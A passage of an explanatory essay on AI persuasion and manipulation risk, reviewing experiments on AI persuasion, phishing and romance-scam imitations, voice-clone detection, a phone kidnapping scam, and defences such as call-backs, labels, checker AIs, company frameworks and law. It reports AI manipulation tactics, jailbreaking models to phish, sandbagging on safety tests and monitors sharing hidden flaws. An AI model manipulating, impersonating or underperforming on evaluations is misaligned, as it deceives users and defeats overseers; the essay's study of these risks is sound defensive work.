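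The AI was most effective in finance, where it changed more people's choice of fund than slanted information cards did and made them more likely to stake their bonus. It had no detectable effect on health spending or political donations, although it did make people more willing to sign a petition. Success with one kind of request therefore does not reliably predict success with another. A call about Daniel's loan would also concern finance, but in the study neither fund was clearly a bad choice, the stake was tiny, and no human adviser took part.

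Akbulut and colleagues also compared an AI told to manipulate people with one that had the same goal but no such instruction. In conversations about public policy, the first used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies and the second in 8.8%, yet the two were about equally successful. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, though some other tactics were associated with more. An AI trying to mislead someone might therefore do just as well by sounding reasonable.

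### Petitions and donations

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments in which 14,779 British adults talked to an AI for about seven minutes. Compared with a neutral chat, a persuasive one raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Signing took little effort, but people had to leave the survey, enter their name and email address on another website, and agree to receive updates from the campaign.

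The AI increased signing mainly among people who already supported the cause, and changed attitudes mainly among those who didn't. This may explain why its effects on attitudes and actions were not clearly correlated. The AI mostly got supporters to act on views they already held, which is almost the opposite of leading people against their own interests.

The first experiment also offers rare evidence on whether people resist more when the stake is higher. The researchers gave each participant a random bonus of 50p, £1, £2 or £4 and let them donate any part of it to the organisation behind the petition. On average, the AI increased donations by 4.9% of the bonus. Among people with £2 or £4, the increase was 12p, or about 4% of the bonus if the two groups were equally large. The AI's effect therefore did not fall sharply as the stake grew, but the largest bonus was only a five-hundredth of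 what Daniel stood to lose.

Neither petition experiment included human persuaders. The best comparison with trained humans remains the charity contest, in which the AI raised over three times as much extra money as professional fundraisers. Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants thought the AI was more empathetic than the fundraisers, so warmth doesn't seem to have given the humans an advantage. However, participants gave at most £1 to a children's charity, which is hardly against anyone's interests.

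### Imitations of fraud

Fraud victims act against their own interests, and researchers have tested AI on harmless imitations of fraud. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) sent 112 recruited participants emails that imitated phishing, in which criminals try to get people to click on a dangerous link. People clicked on 30–44% of the emails written by GPT-4 and 69–79% of those humans designed with a specialised method. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), 54% of recipients clicked on AI-written emails and 54% on emails by human experts, compared with 12% in a control group. The two studies used different participants and methods, so comparing their figures doesn't give a precise measure of the AI's progress. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) tested AI-written emails on 108 older volunteers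 in California, some of whom clicked.

Narayanan and Kapoor would predict this tie with human experts, although the models tested are now about two years old. Clicking on a link is also a weak test, because these participants lost nothing by clicking, and even in a real fraud a click is often only the first step. Many people who will click on a link would never hand over their savings.

Only one of these experiments, *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), examined a longer deception. For a week, 22 people exchanged messages with two partners they believed were human, but one was an AI. They trusted the AI more, and 46% complied with its requests, compared with 18% for the human operators. With 22 participants, that would be about ten people against four, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

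The experiment imitated the early part of a romance scam, in which the criminal wins the victim's trust over weeks or months. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from real operations, where low-level workers built up the trust and then handed the victim to senior staff, who took the money. Victims often lost tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. The AI did well at the low-level workers' part, but nobody tested it on the senior staff's part.

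These losses show that human fraudsters can lead some people to act disastrously against their own interests. But they, like cult recruiters, concentrate on the people who seem easiest to influence, so they might have given up on Daniel on the first day.

### How far the sceptics' prediction stands

No experiment has refuted Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because none has combined a seriously harmful act with trained human rivals. The quiz comes closest, and a rough calculation shows how much the missing training could matter. In the contest with expert persuaders, coached debaters moved people about twice as far as random laypeople did. If training helped as much in the quiz, human persuaders would lower accuracy by

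7.8 × (9.7 / 4.7) ≈ 16 points,

so Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 15.1, would only have tied with them. Newer models would probably do better. In the conspiracy experiments, for instance, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points and standard GPT-4o by 11.9, although the two models talked to different groups of people.

The original argument for the prediction was that trained humans are already close to the limit of possible persuasion. That argument has become weaker now that AI has beaten them in typed conversations about policy and in raising money for charity. A sceptic defending the prediction would have to explain why this advantage should disappear when the people being persuaded have something to lose.

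People's resistance to bad advice makes persuasion harder for humans too, so it doesn't explain why an AI would lose its advantage over them. In the quiz, Claude kept its advantage when its advice went against people's interests. People followed its wrong advice 10.3 percentage points more often than wrong advice from the human persuaders. For correct advice, the gap was only 3.5 points, partly because nearly everyone accepted correct advice from either source, which left little room for Claude to do better.

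The prediction is therefore probably wrong about current models when losses are small, even though the quiz used untrained rivals. The experiments provide almost no direct evidence either way about losses as large as Daniel's. Sceptics have a stronger case if they claim only that most people would refuse. Even in the quiz, where little was at stake, people gave the right answer more often than not when Claude argued for the wrong one.

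## Cloned voices and impersonation

Daniel would probably refuse to send £2,000 to a stranger, however well the stranger argued, but he might send it to his sister without asking for a reason. This is why some people think impersonation is a more immediate danger than superhuman persuasion.

The view amounts to a simple product:

chance that Daniel pays = chance that he believes the caller is his sister × chance that he would pay his sister.

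Suppose, for illustration, that Daniel would believe the cloned voice was his sister's 40% of the time, and would help his real sister 70% of the time. The call would then succeed 28% of the time. If a human fraudster posing as a lender would succeed with 1% of people like Daniel, an AI twice as persuasive would succeed with 2%. On these numbers, a good imitation would help a mediocre talker far more than doubling their persuasiveness would.

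The second factor also limits what impersonation can achieve. A caller using the sister's voice can get only what Daniel would give her, which might be £2,000 but probably not his house. He may also discover the deception the next time he speaks to her. Impersonation therefore works much better for a quick theft than for changing someone's beliefs lastingly. It isn't superpersuasion, because Daniel only does what he would gladly have done for his sister.

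### A mother who heard her daughter's voice

Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, testified to the US Senate's committee on aging about a phone call she received in May 2026 (*The Worst Day of My Life*, 2026). A man asked who she was, said he had her daughter, and asked whether the daughter had panic attacks. Del Mastro then heard a woman crying and apologising, and was certain it was her daughter Sarah. The man said Sarah had witnessed a drug deal, and he demanded $20,000.

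Over the next five and a half hours, he threatened to kill the family or sell Sarah. Del Mastro and her husband sent four payments totalling $5,400. About four hours into the call, she heard the voice again, saying "I'm so sorry Mom, I love you". The man then claimed to have released Sarah outside a shop. When Sarah wasn't there, Del Mastro rang her and found she was at work.

No published evidence establishes that the voice was a clone. Del Mastro's testimony mentions no recording or technical analysis of it. *Woman loses thousands to scammer using suspected AI to mimic daughter's voice* (Leib, 2026), an ABC News report, said that police were still investigating. The AI Incident Database's entry, *Deborah Del Mastro*, says only that the scammers "reportedly" used AI, while the television station WSLS (2026) stated as fact that they did. In an appeal for donations, *Support for Deborah and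 Paul After a Terrifying Scam*, Del Mastro wrote that she had no idea how the criminal had connected her to her daughter's voice.

The voice could also have been a crying accomplice. Del Mastro quotes only a few words from it, and sobbing hides much of what makes a voice distinctive. The man's opening questions would also fit someone who had dialled a number without knowing who would answer, although he may have been pretending not to know. If he used an accomplice, the case would still support the view that a trusted voice can persuade someone without an argument, but would suggest that criminals can imitate one without AI.

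Whatever its source, the voice mattered mainly because it convinced Del Mastro that the kidnapping was real. Strangers made all the threats. Given what she believed, paying was reasonable, and nothing suggests that she was unusually gullible. She is a Navy veteran who told ABC that she is usually very good in a crisis.

### What the loss figures cover

Americans lost more than $893 million to AI-related scams in 2025, according to FBI figures reported by WSLS. That total covers all AI-related scams, so it doesn't show how much people lost to cloned voices. A few very large thefts could also account for much of such a total. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) mentions a theft of $25 million, about 4,600 times Del Mastro's loss, that involved a deepfake video call.

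Victims often can't tell whether a criminal used AI. They may report a voice clone when they actually heard a sobbing accomplice, or report an ordinary fraud when a good clone of a bank employee fooled them. These errors could make the total too high or too low, and forecasts based on it will have the same problem.

*AI Voice Cloning* (2026), from the security software vendor Trend Micro, says that today's voice-cloning scams succeed even when the accent is wrong and the story has gaps. If that is right, many victims aren't judging the voice closely, and more accurate clones might increase losses less than one would expect. They could still fool someone like Daniel, who might notice a wrong accent.

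### How often clones of strangers pass for real

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested listeners with recordings of 220 people in the United States and clones of their voices. In one test, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both, without being told that some voices were artificial. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners judged them to be the same person about 80% of the time. When the clips came from two different real people whose voices software had matched for similarity, the typical listener mistook them for the same person in only 11% of pairs, so the clones sounded much closer to their originals than a similar-sounding stranger would.

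Another 300 people heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. These results are compatible with the 80% figure, because someone can notice that a voice sounds slightly artificial and still recognise whose voice it is. When Daniel answers the phone, he will automatically notice who seems to be speaking, but he will ask whether the voice is artificial only if something has made him suspicious.

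Listeners were even worse at telling clones from people in a study at Queen Mary University of London. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) tested 50 British listeners on 40 human voices and clones of the same speakers, each reading one sentence. Listeners thought that 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices were human, a difference that could be due to chance. Lavan said in the university's *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices* that making the clones took little expertise, a few minutes of recordings and almost no money.

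Müller and Choong ran the largest listening test, an online game in which 1,768 people judged real speech and the output of 138 speech systems. The table compares the three studies on the same basis.

| Listening test | Fake voices taken for real | Real voices taken for real |
|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 39% | 67% |
| Lavan and colleagues, first test of clones | 58% | 62% |
| Lavan and colleagues, repeat test | 70% | 72% |
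| Müller and Choong, all systems | 29% | 64% |
| Müller and Choong, commercial systems only | 39% | 64% |

Part of the difference probably comes from how the researchers prepared the recordings. Lavan and colleagues removed breaths and background noise from both human and cloned speech, removing clues that listeners might have used. In the study by Barrington and colleagues, every listener correctly classified the same six recordings, which were all real and contained hesitations, mouth clicks and background noise. A phone call from Daniel's sister would normally contain these too.

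A bad phone line wouldn't necessarily expose a cloned voice. Slator, a language-industry news site, reported in April 2026 that researchers Patti Adank and Han Wang found clones were up to 13.4% easier to understand in noise than the people they imitated. Listeners in the study could still tell clones from humans in around 70% of cases.

Müller and Choong's players spotted fakes about as well as participants in a similar 2021 test (71.2% against 72.9%), but they recognised fewer of the real recordings (64.1% against 72.7%). Müller and Choong conclude that people increasingly distrust authentic speech. The Queen Mary study suggests another explanation. Its listeners accepted 81% of the human voices as real when the other voices were obviously artificial, but only 62% of the same recordings when the others were clones. The better fakes in the 2026 game may therefore have made players doubt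 the real clips, even if they were no more suspicious of voices in daily life than people were in 2021.

This doubt makes listening an unreliable way to detect fake calls. Suppose that 1 in 100 urgent calls in a relative's voice is fake, and that people judge them as accurately as the players judged real speech and commercial fakes. Out of 1,000 calls, they would reject about 6 of the 10 fakes, but also about 355 of the 990 real calls. More than 98% of the calls they rejected would come from relatives who needed help. People would probably be less suspicious on the phone than in the game, where half of the clips were fake, so they would reject fewer real calls but believe more fake ones.

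Practice helps only a little. Players' accuracy rose from 67% in their first five rounds to 71% after fifteen, and levelled off after about twenty. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) likewise reports only modest gains from training people to listen for particular cues.

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) points out another limitation, that most listening tests use short, neutral clips without the urgency or emotional appeals of a real scam. In *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) gave 30 people a light memory task while they judged newsreaders' voices. The task didn't generally make them worse at spotting clones, but it didn't reproduce the distress of hearing what sounds like one's daughter begging for her life.

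### Clones of people the listener knows

In nearly all of these tests, the listeners had never met the speakers. Daniel has heard his sister all his life, so he might catch an odd rhythm that a stranger would miss. But recognising her voice might also stop him from listening critically.

Findings conflict on whether knowing a voice helps listeners tell it from a clone. López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese*, played real and cloned interviews with Spanish celebrities to 28 Spanish listeners. The listeners were right 76.7% of the time when they knew the celebrity's voice and 73.9% when they didn't, which is not a detectable difference. The same paper cites a survey of 200 people in which accuracy was about 80% for familiar voices and 50% for unfamiliar ones. In a third study, described by Gohsen and colleagues, people who heard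 a clone of a professor they knew judged it correctly in only 37% of cases. They could also answer "no idea", so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

Friends' voices are a better test of cloning than celebrities' voices. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, researchers cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other, then had 47 of them rate recordings and clones of their own voice and the other person's. Another 47 people who knew none of the speakers rated the same clips. The strangers tended to rate the clones above the real recordings on traits such as trustworthiness and competence, while people who knew the speaker rated the clones lower or about the same. Clones got better ratings the closer they seemed to the real voice. Knowing the speaker therefore seems to give some protection against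 a poor clone, but less against a good one.

The experiment closest to Daniel's case is *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), which imitated scam calls with seven pairs of relatives or friends. One person in each pair received a call that seemed to come from a number they trusted, in which the other's cloned voice made a request. The researchers concluded that the combination of voice and number was "highly persuasive", and participants expected it to work best in a supposed family emergency. The study directly supports the impersonation view, but it was small, and the effect of the voice can't be separated from that of the familiar number.

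A familiar voice seems much less powerful when nobody is deceived about who is speaking. In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026), Kuch, van Lier and colleagues gave an animated character the cloned voice of someone the participants knew. The 17 participants in the first study knew the speaker as their lecturer, and the 65 in the second followed one of two social media creators. Participants in both studies rated the real person from memory, then rated the character in both the familiar voice and an unfamiliar one. If a familiar voice transfers a person's reputation to a character, the character's ratings should have moved towards the person's.

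They mostly didn't. Among the students, the familiar voice brought ratings closer on likability and agreeableness, but among the creators' followers it did so only on extraversion. It had no detectable effect on trust, which Kuch and colleagues measured only in the second study. Participants often recognised the voice, but many found the character's face stiff and artificial. A phone call doesn't have this problem, and Kuch and colleagues acknowledge that family voices might work differently. Still, the result suggests that the voice of Daniel's sister influences him in the call because he believes she is on the line, and that it would give his AI assistant little extra influence if he knew the assistant was speaking.

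### Keeping up the imitation in conversation

A recording only has to sound like the person being imitated, but in a live conversation an imitator also has to answer questions, know what that person and the listener have been through together, and talk the way that person talks. AI systems that hold spoken conversations in real time are now ordinary consumer products, so an AI can certainly keep a phone call going. It is much less clear whether it can do so while posing as a particular person to someone who knows that person well.

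Spontaneous speech is harder to copy than reading aloud. López-Jareño and colleagues found that Spanish listeners identified 71% of cloned interviews in their own language as artificial, but only 51% of cloned audiobook passages. One reason may be that clones often fail to reproduce the way a speaker's pitch rises and falls, as Bakkouche, McGhee and colleagues (2025) noted in *Finding the Human Voice in AI*. Barrington and colleagues also found that people judged longer and unscripted clips more accurately. These researchers suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to keep them talking, although their follow-up test had only 30 listeners and couldn't separate the effect of length from that of spontaneity.

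A longer conversation also gives an imitator more chances to get a fact wrong. Suppose that each exchange carries a 5% chance that Daniel notices something odd, whether in the sound or in what his "sister" remembers. The chance that he notices nothing is

- 0.95³ ≈ 86% after 3 exchanges
- 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 13% after 40.

If the AI had read years of messages between Daniel and his sister and reduced the risk to 1% per exchange, it would have a 67% chance of getting through all 40 exchanges. Personal data may therefore help an impersonator a good deal, even though it adds little to a political argument. The imitation doesn't have to be very accurate, because the AI only needs an answer that Daniel's sister could have given. Digital twins are poor at predicting people's actual answers to unfamiliar questions, but an impersonator doesn't need to do that.

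Known cases have mostly avoided the problem by keeping the imitation short. In January 2024, a robocall in President Biden's voice told Democratic voters not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. According to Barrington and colleagues, a political consultant arranged the call, and a magician made the audio with commercial cloning software for $150. The recording lasted 40 seconds, and listeners could not ask questions. Del Mastro heard the supposed Sarah only twice. A caller who claims an emergency has an excuse to say little, and crying or a bad line can explain anything that sounds wrong.

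Tegmark's Prometheus, by contrast, has to impersonate a dead woman to her husband for a whole night. Nobody seems to have tested whether a current AI could do anything similar with a living person's family. The evidence that impersonation is a near-term danger therefore applies much more to brief emergencies than to an imitation that has to stay convincing through a long conversation.

### Whether speaking makes an AI more persuasive

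An AI's voice might help it persuade people even if it isn't impersonating anyone. In Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* (2026), the marketing researcher Kimberly Hyun discusses a study she co-wrote for the Journal of Marketing Research, which found that people are more easily persuaded by voices similar to their own. The researchers first compared the voices of entrepreneurs on the television programme Shark Tank with those of the investors they pitched to. They then studied pitches on the funding site Kickstarter, where they had no recordings of the investors, so they measured how close each entrepreneur's voice was to an average one.

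Evidence from real pitches can't rule out other explanations, such as entrepreneurs and investors from similar backgrounds getting on better. But the researchers also ran experiments in which AI voices were more persuasive when they somewhat resembled the participant's voice. *AI-determined similarity increases likability and trustworthiness of human voices* reports that people like and trust a voice more when software rates it as similar to their own.

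Hyun says similarity matters most when people have little else to judge by, and that a voice too much like one's own might seem creepy. If she is right, similarity would have a weak effect in the call to Daniel, who can also judge by his sister's identity and her story. It is more relevant to an assistant that hears him speak every day and could gradually begin to sound like him.

There is little direct evidence comparing speech with text. In their experiments on how beliefs change during a conversation, Moore and colleagues had 24 people talk with GPT-5 aloud, in turns of up to 30 seconds. The AI changed their views more than a conversation on an unrelated subject did. But participants could also read a transcript as they talked, and their results were not compared with those of typed persuasion. The result therefore shows that an AI can persuade people in speech, but not that speech makes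 it more persuasive. Video has no obvious advantage over text. In the experiment on college fees by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, a teacher's video and a text chatbot had almost the same effect, although the chatbot could also reply to what people said.

Hearing someone speak affects how people see them. Lavan and colleagues cite research in which people who heard a person's words instead of reading them thought a job candidate more employable and were less inclined to dehumanise a political opponent. In their own study, listeners rated cloned voices as slightly more dominant than real ones but not detectably more trustworthy.

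An AI could lose some of its present advantage by speaking instead of typing. In the contest with expert persuaders, the AI lost its lead when it had to write as slowly and briefly as people do, and speaking would slow it down too. At a normal speaking rate of 150 words a minute, its average message of 294 words would take about two minutes to speak, and few people would listen that long without interrupting. The elite debaters could say about four times as many words as they typed in the same time. On the phone, a skilled human might therefore do about as well as an AI, unless the AI had some advantage in speech that doesn't show up in typed conversations.

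One such advantage could be the ability to detect emotion in a person's voice. Hyun points out that people's speech reveals their emotional state, and an AI that noticed fear or hesitation in Daniel's voice could adapt at once. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea with heart rate and pupil size. Wearing virtual-reality headsets, 24 people each had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against their opinions. In two of the conversations, the headset passed these signals to the AI, and for the first half of the session participants didn't know that it could.

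While the sensing was secret, participants rated the AI's persuasiveness 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it didn't. Over the whole session, they moved towards the AI's position in 53% of conversations with sensing and 26% of those without. Most experiments have found much smaller effects from using facts about a person's age or politics. The result fits the idea that knowing someone's current state is more useful than knowing their traits.

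However, the sample was very small, and the version with the signals also had extra instructions to work out the person's state and choose a suitable tone. Those instructions could have helped even if the signals were useless. To test this, Wei and colleagues would need to give the AI the same instructions with another person's heartbeat.

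## What could limit such manipulation

Daniel could have stopped the call in his sister's voice by hanging up and ringing her. This would have worked however good the imitation was, because his real sister would have answered. Labels, a second AI, company rules and laws might also protect him, but each limits only some of the ways an AI could influence him.

### Calling back and other identity checks

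A call-back works because the phone network connects an outgoing call to whoever holds the number. The number shown on an incoming call is much weaker evidence, since callers can falsify it. In the small experiment that imitated scam calls between relatives, the cloned voice seemed to come from a number the listener trusted. American phone companies now attach digital signatures to many calls. These help the receiving company check that the caller is entitled to use the number, but they don't verify who is speaking.

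An agreed family phrase is useful when a relative can't be reached, for example because the caller claims to have lost their phone. It must be something an AI couldn't find in the family's data, so the name of a childhood pet is a poor choice, as is any phrase Daniel and his sister have ever typed in a message. They should agree on it in person and never say it to a caller who hasn't said it first. Otherwise, an impostor could ring Daniel's sister in his voice, ask for the phrase and then use it on Daniel.

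In the original story, Daniel's own assistant makes the call. If he then asks the assistant to ring his sister, it could connect him to the same synthetic voice. To avoid this, he would have to call her from a device that the assistant doesn't control.

The main weakness of these checks is that people have to remember to use them. In the earlier illustration, a cloned voice got money from Daniel 28% of the time. If a check always exposes the impostor and he makes one with probability *c*, the call succeeds with probability

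28% × (1 − *c*).

If Daniel checks half the time, the fraud's success rate falls to 14%. He would have to check more than 96% of the time to bring it down to the 1% that a human fraudster posing as a lender would achieve. Deborah Del Mastro's call to her daughter exposed the fraud at once, but she made it only after five and a half hours.

Daniel could avoid this problem with a rule that doesn't depend on suspicion, such as never sending money during a call he didn't start. His bank could also delay the payment. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. They also have a reason to do so, because they must usually reimburse up to £85,000 when a fraudster tricks a customer into making a domestic transfer.

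Identity checks protect people only against impersonation. If the assistant speaks as itself and gives Daniel bad advice about his loan, ringing his sister to check her identity will not protect him.

### Labels and disclosure

Many proposed rules would require AI systems to identify themselves, but disclosure seems to do almost nothing to reduce persuasion by argument. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025, later published in PNAS Nexus) tested this with 1,601 Americans. Each read a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. Compared with no label, the AI label changed the increase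 by 0.11 points (95% interval from −1.73 to 1.96).

Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain the result. The researchers deliberately chose policies on which few people had firm views, and calling the AI an "expert" may have made it more credible. But *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) found the same with a plainer label in live conversations. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot that had secret instructions to persuade them with facts. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr varied only what people learned about the chatbot.

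| What participants were told | Average change in support |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 points |
| That they were talking to an AI | 13.1 points |
| The same, plus the chatbot's aim and its instructions | 6.3 points |

The plain label probably failed because people already knew what it disclosed. In every group, at least 98% knew they had talked to a chatbot, and 29.5% of those who saw no label wrongly remembered seeing one.

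The fuller disclosure quoted the chatbot's instructions, including one to hide its purpose. It roughly halved the effect, and people argued back more. They also wrote slightly more messages than the group that had been told nothing, so they weren't simply leaving early. The experiment can't show whether the aim, the method or the attempt at concealment made people warier. A chatbot that had openly declared its intentions still moved people by 6 points.

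Disclosure did less in the ebook experiment by Salvi and colleagues, where a warning and "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence. The researchers also asked people which books the chatbot had favoured. With the labels, an average of 35% of the books people named were actually sponsored, compared with 18% without them, counting people who noticed no bias as zero. Many people therefore saw a label on a book and still didn't conclude that the chatbot was promoting it. Learning that a shop promotes some products is also less alarming than reading a secret instruction to conceal a motive.

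Disclosure should be far more effective against impersonation, because it removes the false belief that the scam depends on. Daniel would be unlikely to send £2,000 if the call began with a notice that the voice was synthetic. Some influence may survive the notice, since *Seeing is Believing* reports experiments in which deepfake videos still influenced people who knew they were fake. But those people were forming an impression of someone, whereas Daniel pays only because he thinks his sister is asking.

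A criminal won't provide the notice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr make a similar point about campaigns, whose disclosures depend on the campaign's honesty. They want such statements to be binding and open to audit. Disclosure rules can therefore restrain a company or political party with a reputation to lose, but they offer little protection from a fraudster.

### A second AI that checks the first

A second AI could check factual claims, point out manipulative tactics or screen calls. It is the only one of these barriers that could respond to argument, personalisation and impersonation as they happen.

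The best evidence for fact-checking comes from the conspiracy experiments, where a second AI conversation that corrected the first one's false claims more than reversed the change in belief. But a manipulator would try to prevent such a conversation, and Daniel would have to want it. Fact-checking would also miss an AI that misleads people with carefully selected true statements, as GPT-4o did when the researchers told it to be accurate.

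*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes an interface that shows users a language model's manipulative tactics. It could help with arguments that are true but one-sided, because it focuses on how the model persuades. The paper cites earlier research on how people get used to security warnings and stop noticing them. Any tool that interrupts users often runs the same risk.

False alarms in call screening matter less if responding to them takes little effort. Suppose that 10 in 1,000 urgent calls from relatives are fake, and that a detector correctly classifies 95% of both real and fake calls. It will flag 9 or 10 fake calls and about 50 real ones. Someone who refused to help any flagged caller would abandon many relatives in trouble. If people instead respond to each alarm by calling the relative back, they make about 60 short calls and don't have to remember to check on their own. However,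 a better voice clone might evade the detector, and the lack of an alarm would then be falsely reassuring.

It is more serious if the two AIs share a fault. Suppose the checker misses 10% of the assistant's lies for ordinary reasons. If the two systems are independent, 10% of the lies get through. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that both have the same hidden flaw, perhaps because they are versions of one model, and that a flawed checker never objects. The share that gets through is

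0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 37%.

Cutting the checker's ordinary miss rate tenfold, to 1%, reduces this to just under 31%, whereas removing the shared flaw reduces it to 10%. A mediocre checker from another company may therefore be more useful than an excellent one from the same company.

The checker also needs its own sources. If it reads Daniel's post through his assistant, it will get the same forged letter from the lender. To work well, it needs his trust and access to his messages, the same things that made the assistant dangerous. Another person can sometimes do the job with less access. Daniel's wife might have seen through the offer immediately, but he had hidden the debt from her, and an AI's file on him would show that.

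### What the companies promise

AI companies could limit manipulation by testing how well their models manipulate people and withholding or restricting those that do it too well. The companies disagree about whether this is practical.

OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked persuasion as one of four categories of catastrophic risk, alongside hacking, weapons of mass destruction and autonomous action by models. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It states that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but does not specify which criteria they fail. It adds that many of these risks need solutions "at a systemic or societal level".

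The severity test alone would exclude cases like Daniel's. OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An AI would have to defraud more than 70 million people like Daniel of £2,000 (about $2,700) each to cause $200 billion in losses. This threshold suits a policy on catastrophes, but a model's falling below it is weak evidence that it couldn't manipulate a particular person.

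OpenAI still addresses persuasion in other ways. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the change, lists rules for how its models should behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. An unnamed safety researcher told Fortune (2025) that the change was reasonable, because persuasion is hard to test before release and less clear-cut than help with a weapon. Another expert quoted there called it a mistake, given how persuasive models were becoming. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that some of the response must come from society but thinks OpenAI should still do its part.

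The critics have the stronger argument about measurement. Persuasion is now one of the more thoroughly measured abilities of AI, and randomised experiments have tested it on tens of thousands of people. The supporters are right that those experiments measure modest changes of opinion, and nobody has shown how to use them to estimate the risk of catastrophe.

OpenAI has since partly restored persuasion to its policies to comply with European and Californian rules. The *Frontier Governance Framework* it wrote for this purpose lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. The framework defines levels of danger for the other three risks but not for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and prefers to monitor models after release. The framework's examples of manipulation are influence operations, election interference and other campaigns aimed at public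 opinion.

By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. The April 2026 version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), keeps it. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe harm could reasonably result. Google would then have to make a documented case that its safeguards were adequate before releasing the model publicly. The framework also describes the threshold as exploratory.

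Google tests its models against this threshold with experiments like those of Akbulut and colleagues, and Google DeepMind (2026) reports using them on Gemini 3 Pro. According to the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), Elon Musk's company xAI also tests for harmful manipulation, and groups it with weapons and hacking as an ability that people could misuse. By 2026, all three companies had recognised the risk in published documents, but OpenAI and Google were still working out how to judge it.

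Tests before release also depend on the model showing what it can do. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on whether the model recognised tests of chemical and biological risks and deliberately underperformed. This concern applies at least as strongly to tests of manipulation, which measure the ability to mislead people.

Google recommends only moderately strict protection against theft of a model that reaches the manipulation threshold, because it expects the harm to develop fairly slowly and thinks "social defenses" could deal with large-scale misuse. OpenAI also expects much of the solution to come from society. Both companies are therefore relying partly on call-backs, rival advice and laws, and neither has shown that these would be enough.

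A company could also make its models less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues eliminated the AI's lead over coached debaters by making it write as slowly and briefly as they did. People took almost as many turns per conversation with the slower AI, 6.4 compared with 6.5. But it still moved their views by almost 10 points, and customers pay for fast, full answers. Such a limit might be acceptable for political conversations, if the software could reliably recognise them. None of these measures would restrain someone running an open-source model on their own computer.

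### What the law forbids

If a person arranged the call to Daniel, it would be fraud in Britain whether or not they used AI. The law is less suited to a debt-collection system that learned to make such calls without anyone intending it, because criminal fraud requires a dishonest person.

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act partly closes this gap. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It covers systems that have this effect as well as those built to achieve it. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, which might include Daniel's debts. Companies that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

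The limits of the ban are still unclear. A court might not consider losing £2,000 significant harm, and it could be very hard to prove that an assistant's emphasis on certain facts was manipulative. The Act also generally protects only people in the EU, so it would help Daniel if he lived in Dublin but not in Leeds.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that companies should assess. The code focuses on manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions, so it would apply more readily to the politician whose AI turned them against an adviser than to Daniel.

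Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026 and requires chatbots to identify themselves to users as AI. This kind of label made no difference in the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr. They suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which don't cover chatbots. These rules require an advertisement to name its sponsor and, if it uses personal data to select its audience, to explain how.

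In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on phone calls, so callers generally need a person's prior consent to use one, except in emergencies. The ruling came weeks after the fake Biden robocall. The commission later fined the consultant behind the robocall $6 million, and a phone company that carried the calls agreed to pay $1 million. However, the Supreme Court decided in June 2025 that trial courts don't have to follow the commission's reading of this law, which makes the ruling less secure than a statute.

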